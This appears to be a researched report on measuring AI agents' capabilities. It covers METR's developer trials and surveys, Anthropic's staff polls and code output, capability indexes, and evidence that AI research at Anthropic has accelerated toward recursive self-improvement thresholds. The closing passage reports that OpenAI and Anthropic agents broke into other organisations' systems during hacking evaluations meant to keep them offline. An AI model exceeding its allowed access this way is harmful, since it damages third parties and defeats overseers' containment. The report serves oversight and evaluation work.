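Average quality is the wrong measure of how much deliberate harm an agent could do, because an attack only has to work once. A maintainer might reject the attacker's program as messy and badly documented, but it could still succeed. If each attempt to break into a system has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent often fails repeatedly for the same reason, and a failed attack may alert the defenders. Even so, an agent that succeeds too rarely to be useful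 for ordinary work could be a serious security threat. Developers should therefore base security decisions on the best an agent can do in many attempts, and use whole-work grading to decide which jobs to give it.

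## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds people up

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still save its user a lot of time. *Uplift* is how much more people accomplish with AI than without it, and the companies' research thresholds depend on this measure. For its High level, OpenAI compares a model's help to that of a mid-career engineer, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask whether AI has sped up progress.

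Task scores don't measure uplift because they leave out the user's time. Suppose an agent succeeds at half the jobs that would take its user an hour, and each job takes 5 minutes to explain. If checking the result takes 10 minutes, the user spends 15 minutes on every job and another hour on the half that the agent gets wrong, an average of 45 minutes. If the agent's code is so tangled that checking takes 35 minutes, the average rises to 70 minutes and the user would be faster alone, though the agent's score is still 50%.

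People also mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes several measures. One compares AI's value to a company with the value of making every employee work faster, and another compares it with the value of having more employees. Doubling the number of employees is worth much less than doubling their speed. A third measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That figure can be very high even if the company gains little, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

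### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed real bug fixes and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

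Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin toss and measuring the time each one took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

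Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial they still thought it had cut their time by 20%, which would have brought the same job down to 48 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of nearly 40%.

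The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. METR also found evidence that the AI struggled with such large projects and missed things that the developers knew from experience.

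Someone starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might have gained a great deal from the same tools, and METR warned against generalising from its result. The slowdown is now only of historical interest because the models are long out of date. The gap between felt and measured speed still matters because companies still ask their staff how much AI helps them.

### The February 2026 follow-up

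METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported the results from more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

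Both of the new intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what the developers said in interviews.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

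Withholding tasks from the trial can hide much of the time AI saves, as an invented example shows. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to about 14, a saving of about 30%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, METR measures a saving of only 10%.

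An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found some signs of this pattern among the submitted tasks. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The data can't show how much AI would have sped up the tasks that nobody submitted.

Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

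METR is considering several redesigns. It could pay more for a short, intensive trial, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks, which would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the rules. But the developers keenest to use AI would then be even less likely to join, and METR would need more developers to detect the same effect.

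### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Surveys don't require persuading people to give up AI, but they depend on people's judgement of what they would have done without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, about the value of their work as well as its speed. METR asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

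The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On the three questions about value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. When asked one of those questions about different dates, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

METR gives an example of why speed can rise so much more than value. An academic uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and spends a tenth of the working week on it. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the measured speed-up is:

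0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

In one week, the academic did work that would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, but most of that work was a website that wasn't worth making before AI. A company that used this figure to judge whether AI was speeding up its research would be badly misled.

Even the value figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

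The sample was also far from random: only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. Because the same people reported both speed and value, the survey is better evidence about the difference between the two than about the average gain among technical workers.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its staff more directly about its own threshold. For its February 2026 risk report, it surveyed 16 technical staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better scaffolding and tools, was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity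 by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

In April, Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview with 18 people. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of them thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

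Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a larger poll about output, which 130 members of the company's research teams answered in March. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project respondents would have worked on anyway, which should have limited the website problem. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-reports.

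Greenblatt thought the speedup was much lower. He guessed that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, though he had little confidence in the exact number. He complained that Anthropic had published a startling figure for an unreleased model without giving the exact question or saying how long people had spent on it. If he believed the fourfold figure, he would expect AI to match people at AI research in about two and a half years instead of five. A difference that large would justify a much more careful survey.

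### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic based its "very low" rating in February mainly on the survey of 16 people, because most of its task-based tests were saturated. On one internal set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 was meant to rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only the original report to go on. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Neither a developer nor an outside reviewer can use evidence from public use when deciding whether to release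 a model.

The survey's most important question had a basic flaw, because the lowest option staff could choose, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. Someone who thought the model had a 1% chance of becoming a replacement researcher would have chosen it, and so would someone who thought the chance was 45%. All 16 people could have chosen it and still believed that the risk was substantial.

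Five of the 16 did not choose it at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic didn't follow up with the other 11 in the same way, so it could find mistakes that overstated the model's abilities but not ones that understated them. Staff might also find it harder to give a worrying answer in a direct conversation than on a form.

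One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

The follow-ups also make it hard to compare the two models. Anthropic's published results went from nobody in February to four or five people in April, but before the February follow-up, five of 16 people had given an answer other than "unlikely". The first responses were therefore similar for both models, and much of the published increase may come from how Anthropic handled them. With so few people, even a real change would be hard to detect.

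METR thought the wording might have influenced staff too. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model required the next level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

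Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields, such as energy or weapons, without explaining why AI research would come first. METR also described how progress could speed up enormously before full automation, with AI running every experiment and analysing every result while people only chose the direction of research.

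Anthropic shared confidential material for the review and made no redactions, but it had the right to veto publication. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

### Eight times as much code

Records of output don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

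Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies about researchers' total output. Kwa's simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model of how two inputs combine:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If researchers produce M times as much code and their other work stays the same, their research output is multiplied by M^β, where β is the share of their time that went on coding before AI. Other work includes planning experiments, thinking about results and talking to colleagues. If M = 8 and coding took half of their time, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

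The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for their tasks, although the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same amount, the eightfold increase is worth only about 4.4-fold. Some of the rest may be barely useful, such as a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. The formula gives these results for different assumptions:

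| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| New code is as useful as old; coding was half the job | 8 | 2.8 |
| The same, but coding was 30% of the job | 8 | 1.9 |
| The same, but coding was 70% of the job | 8 | 4.3 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long; coding was half the job | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| AI code is twice as long and half of what remains is useless; coding was half the job | 2 | 1.4 |

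A strict bottleneck outside coding would limit the gain further. Suppose every experiment needs a day of coding and a day of planning and analysis, so a researcher finishes one every two days. If AI made coding instant, the researcher could finish at most one a day, twice as many as before. A researcher who still spent every other day coding would write more code but finish no more experiments than before.

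Kwa argues that the eightfold figure is evidence against such a strict bottleneck, because researchers facing one would use the time they saved for planning and analysis and would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa also tried a more general model in which code and other work can replace each other to varying degrees. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would now be writing code 23 times as fast and spending 17% of their time on it. If they are good substitutes, researchers would be writing it about five times as fast and spending 83% of their time on it. Research output rises by between 2.75 and 2.9 times in both cases.

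This result assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that helps research most. They may not, since generating code with an agent takes little effort and many people enjoy it. The eightfold figure could then reflect researchers writing more code than is useful, and the model would overstate their gains. Kwa acknowledges this possibility but still thinks the true uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree.

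Two points favour a higher estimate. Kwa's calculation assumes AI doesn't help with work other than coding, and a speed-up of 1.3 times there would raise the estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Code output per person also rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so longer code probably explains little of the later growth. But neither point shows that the additional code was useful. Anthropic could narrow the range by recording how its researchers divide their time and checking how much of a sample of merged code is necessary.

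### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI progress by less than that, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt roughly estimates that the speed of research on better algorithms rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, so 2.8-fold uplift would speed up this research by about 1.8 times. Greenblatt attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect, so overall progress would speed up by about 1.5 times.

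Greenblatt estimates that researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, which is Anthropic's research threshold. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic as saying that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Greenblatt doubts that so much would be necessary. Under Greenblatt's main assumptions, the fourfold uplift from the staff poll would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which is below the threshold. With an exponent of 0.7, which Greenblatt also considers somewhat plausible, it would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, which is above the threshold. Whether the threshold is met can therefore depend on how uplift is converted into overall progress, even if everyone agrees on the uplift.

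### Choosing between trials, surveys and output counts

| Method | What it can show | How fast it goes out of date | Which way it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI changes the time that particular tasks take | Within months, because recruiting and testing are slow | Now too low, as the people and tasks that gain most drop out |
| Survey | What people think AI adds, including to work that is hard to measure | With each new model, but it is cheap to repeat | Too high |
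| Output count | How much more people produce | A company can update it every day | Too high, if it counts longer or less useful work in full |

Every estimate here also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so none of them measures the uplift from the strongest current models.

A developer should decide what to use each method for based on the direction in which that method usually errs. A developer that wants to show it is still below a research threshold should start with its staff's estimates, which tend to be too high. If even the most generous estimates imply much less than a doubling of progress, the conclusion is fairly safe. A trial that finds a 4% time saving is much less reassuring, because it may have missed the largest gains. A manager deciding whether agents save enough time to justify cutting staff should give more weight to the trial.

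For planning code review, the raw output count is more useful than any estimate of productivity. Reviewers have to check all the code a company merges, including code that is too long or not worth having. If engineers write eight times as much code and people spend the same total time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the review time it used to. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

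## Measuring the pace of research inside a company

Estimating the pace of AI progress from researchers' productivity requires several uncertain assumptions. A more direct method is to measure how quickly a company's models improve and compare that rate with earlier years. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. It remains unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because the company has withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful.

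### From August to November 2026

Anthropic's August risk report covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company rated the risk from automated research low but was noticeably less confident in that rating than before. Webull reported that Anthropic publicly said AI had greatly increased the speed of research, but had not doubled it.

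A confidential version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in it. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

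The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But the threshold was a doubling, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to that threshold and how uncertain it was. The public version left out both.

In the first week of November, Anthropic went further in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

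METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls its early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in its investigation nor saw the unredacted results, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

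### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the investigation alongside the review, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the practical details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

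METR spent eleven weeks on this assessment and saw far more than it had in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, when it had ten business days with the model. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended heavily on data from the company.

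Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. AP (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only tasks with a clear goal.

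### How a capabilities index works

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index is meant to make models comparable even though developers test them on different benchmarks and replace benchmarks that become too easy with harder ones. Because of these differences, a model's average score can't simply be compared with that of a model from two years earlier.

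Exam boards face the same problem when candidates sit different papers, and they solve it by estimating the difficulty of the papers and the ability of the candidates together. A capabilities index does this with benchmarks and models. In a common version, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts anchor it to a familiar model, as Anthropic does with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

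Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and k is 0.2 for both (all invented figures). A model with an ability of 140 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 should score 98% and 50%. The ten-point gain adds 10 percentage points to the easy score and 38 to the hard one, so someone who followed only the easy benchmark would think progress had almost stopped.

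The index is least precise for the strongest models. A model with an ability of 170 should score 98% even on the hard benchmark, so a few faulty questions could move its estimated ability by several points. Only harder benchmarks can fix this, and there are never many of them. The imprecision matters for measuring acceleration because estimates of the recent rate of progress depend largely on the newest models.

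### Estimating a change of pace

To look for an acceleration, an analyst plots each model's index score against its date and fits a line that may bend at some point. One simple form is:

C = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T)

T is the date of the bend, which in METR's comparison is October 2025. The index rises by b points a year before T and by b + d points a year after it. The acceleration is the new rate divided by the old one, (b + d)/b. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the bend and 19 after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

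This ratio is sensitive to errors in both rates. If the earlier rate was really 12 points a year, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. It also falls to 1.6 if the newest scores are too high and the index rose by only 16 points in the past year.

Bot Mutiny reports these results:

| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
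| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. The interval around it accounts for random error if METR's main method is right, and the second row shows how much the estimate depends on the method. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, while 2.9 would put Anthropic far above its threshold.

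METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier results were understated. If that made its old rate of progress look too slow, the main estimate is too high. The other is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case adding those models could distort the scale and make 1.4 too low for Anthropic.

The fitted line can also make a single jump look like a lasting change of pace. If a company's index score normally rises by 10 points a year, a one-time jump of 9 extra points produces the same 19-point gain that year as a lasting shift to 19 points a year. Only the scores of later models can distinguish the two. In September, Anthropic thought it was seeing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview.

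The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models can still see a one-time jump with no change in the underlying rate, but that the newer internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9.

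This is good evidence against a single jump, provided the analysis dates old and new models in the same way. Dating a model from when staff began using it, rather than from its release, places it earlier on the chart. If analysts dated only the newest models that way, 15 months of progress could look like 12, and an apparent rate of 19 points a year would really be about 15.

### What caused the acceleration

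The index can show that progress sped up, but not why. The obvious alternative to AI assistance is computing power, since a company that suddenly uses much more of it in training will get better models even if its research is no faster. Lorica reports that METR compared the acceleration with Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. In December, Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, which is consistent with METR's conclusion.

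Even with training compute ruled out, new staff, better ideas and new training methods could also explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so the public can't assess it.

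The figure matters a good deal for the threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. The other 0.18 would have happened anyway, so without AI's help Anthropic would now be moving at 1.18 times its old pace. Compared with that, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.6:

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of research, relative both to the company's past record and to the pace it would expect without much help from AI. By that standard, METR's central figures put Anthropic below the threshold. If a fifth of the acceleration came from other causes, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet the threshold, which is still within the range METR considers plausible. Cotra's summary of the policy mentions only the comparison with the past and a plausible link to automation,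 and on that reading Anthropic is at the threshold or just short of it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled at about that time, and that nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024. Its own came in late 2025, was about the same size, and is visible in Epoch's ordinary index even without any internal models.

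This would fit METR's view that something other than AI contributed at the start. It also weakens the argument that AI is the cause because the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, with progress following a roughly straight line at the new rate. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents all day, so if agents alone could double a company's pace, one might expect a second acceleration there. But nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration at each company.

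Public scores are weak evidence about what is happening now at OpenAI, whose strongest models may also be unreleased. METR had interviews and internal records that could separate the effect of a new training method from that of AI doing more of the research, and it concluded that AI was the larger cause. Future models will provide a better test. If the cause is a new training method, progress should continue at about the present rate until the method stops producing gains. If the cause is AI doing more of the research, the rate should tend to rise as the models improve, although harder research problems could hide some of the increase.

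### Cotra's calculation of researchers' labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation uses "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Faster researchers improve only the algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share s of overall progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve at 1 + 1/s times their old rate to double the overall pace. That is three times if they supply half of the progress, and two and a half times if they supply two-thirds.

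Cotra also gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, using the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa (2026) applied to Anthropic's code output:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

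If computing power for experiments grows only as fast as before, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. Doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step raises the estimate further. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. A company moving twice as fast uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the gain in labour might have to be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

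Cotra means that researchers work ten times as fast, as if each had ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to divide up the work and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a speed-up however many people it hired.

The answer is very sensitive to how much labour matters relative to experiments. This table shows the labour gain for different exponents on labour, before allowing for harder problems:

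| Speed-up needed in algorithms | Labour matters less (0.4) | Equal weight (0.5) | Labour matters more (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.7 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.5 times | 9.9 times | 6.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 times | 15.6 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |

Ryan Greenblatt's earlier figure of 5.3 times comes from the same kind of calculation.

Kwa's central estimate in July was a labour gain of only 2.5 times. Part of the difference is that Kwa used figures from the second quarter and counted only help with coding. The difference also depends on the size of the acceleration. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, and AI caused all of it, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labour gain of about 2.6 to 3.2 times, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

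So Cotra's tenfold figure follows from the measured acceleration and can't also be evidence for it. The agreement with staff reports adds little evidence, since people have tended to overstate how much AI helps them, and a calculation with a range this wide would be consistent with many different reports.

Cotra's larger worry is that better models could speed up the research that produces still better ones. An extrapolation she calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

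If problems get harder, as she assumes, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady, so better models may not bring further acceleration. That depends on whether the models' usefulness grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and the public evidence doesn't settle that. Still, forecasters have recently underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

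### Tuned benchmarks, baselines and clear goals

Developers can raise benchmark scores by training their models on similar tasks, without making them much better at other work. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had done this for the model-training contest it used to test Mythos 5.1. Such training distorts measurements of acceleration mainly when the amount of it changes. If Anthropic always did it to the same degree, every score would be somewhat too high, but the measured rate of progress would be about right. If it began doing much more after October 2025, some of the measured acceleration would not be real. Anthropic could check this by comparing its models' progress on old benchmarks with their progress on new ones that it had never used in development.

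The choice of baseline can matter as much. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, by which time Anthropic's staff were already using coding agents. If the agents helped noticeably, the pace without AI was slower than the baseline, and METR's figures understate AI's effect. If nostalgebraist is right, the baseline is instead too low, because it mostly reflects how fast Anthropic moved before it got the full benefit of reasoning training.

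METR's time horizons have the same problem. They have recently grown 1.9 times as fast as the long-run trend but only about 1.2 times as fast as the trend since 2023.

Lorica cautions that most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. An index built from such tasks could start rising twice as fast while the ability to choose a research direction improved much more slowly.

Google's October finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration is another reason to be cautious about assuming that every leading developer has doubled its pace. It doesn't contradict METR, which studied a different company.

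### Who decides, and who can check

Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has crossed the threshold. They have a large interest in the answer, because they judge whether automated research has become dangerous and are also responsible for making it succeed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

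The company's two audiences also had different needs. Anthropic told readers of the public August report, who wanted to know whether it needed stronger safeguards, that the speed-up was below two. It told investors, who wanted to know what might soon affect the business, that it might be about to meet the threshold. Part of the difference was in what Anthropic chose to publish, since the private August report already said that the speed-up might exceed two. Progress between July and November may also have contributed.

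METR's assessment gave the public a second opinion, but Anthropic controlled the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. This was an improvement on the May review, when Anthropic had the right to veto publication altogether. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

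Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious safety reason as well as a commercial one, because if Anthropic has learned how to double the pace of AI research, publishing the details could help its competitors do the same before anyone has adequate safeguards.

Mowshowitz infers, from METR's statement, that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another group of experts might interpret the evidence differently, which is a good reason to let another group review it.

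Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White didn't say in the letter whether Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed.

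Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A technical body may be better than a committee of legislators, because it could check the statistics and has experience of keeping secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests unreleased models, or a similar body elsewhere could examine the same evidence as METR and publish only whether it agreed. Anthropic's competitors would then learn very little, and the public would no longer depend on one evaluator's judgement.

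More access would not make the estimate precise enough for a threshold of exactly two. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, waiting for clear proof of a doubling could delay a decision by many months while the company kept building stronger models. Acting once a doubling is plausible would be safer. By that standard, Anthropic should have acted in August, when it called a doubling plausible in a confidential report. If the alarm proved false, much of the logging and assessment in its plan for crossing the threshold would be far less of a burden than a pause.

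A law that used the threshold would have the same measurement problem. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep people involved. To enforce such a limit, a government would have to choose the index, the baseline and the allowance for computing power before any company approached it. Otherwise, a developer could use a reasonable method to defend any figure from 1.1 to 2.9.

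## What incidents and deployment records show

Companies keep records of what their agents have done, in addition to the tests, surveys and capability indexes that estimate what agents can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from such records that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. All the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

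In early July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them offline and unable to contact one another.

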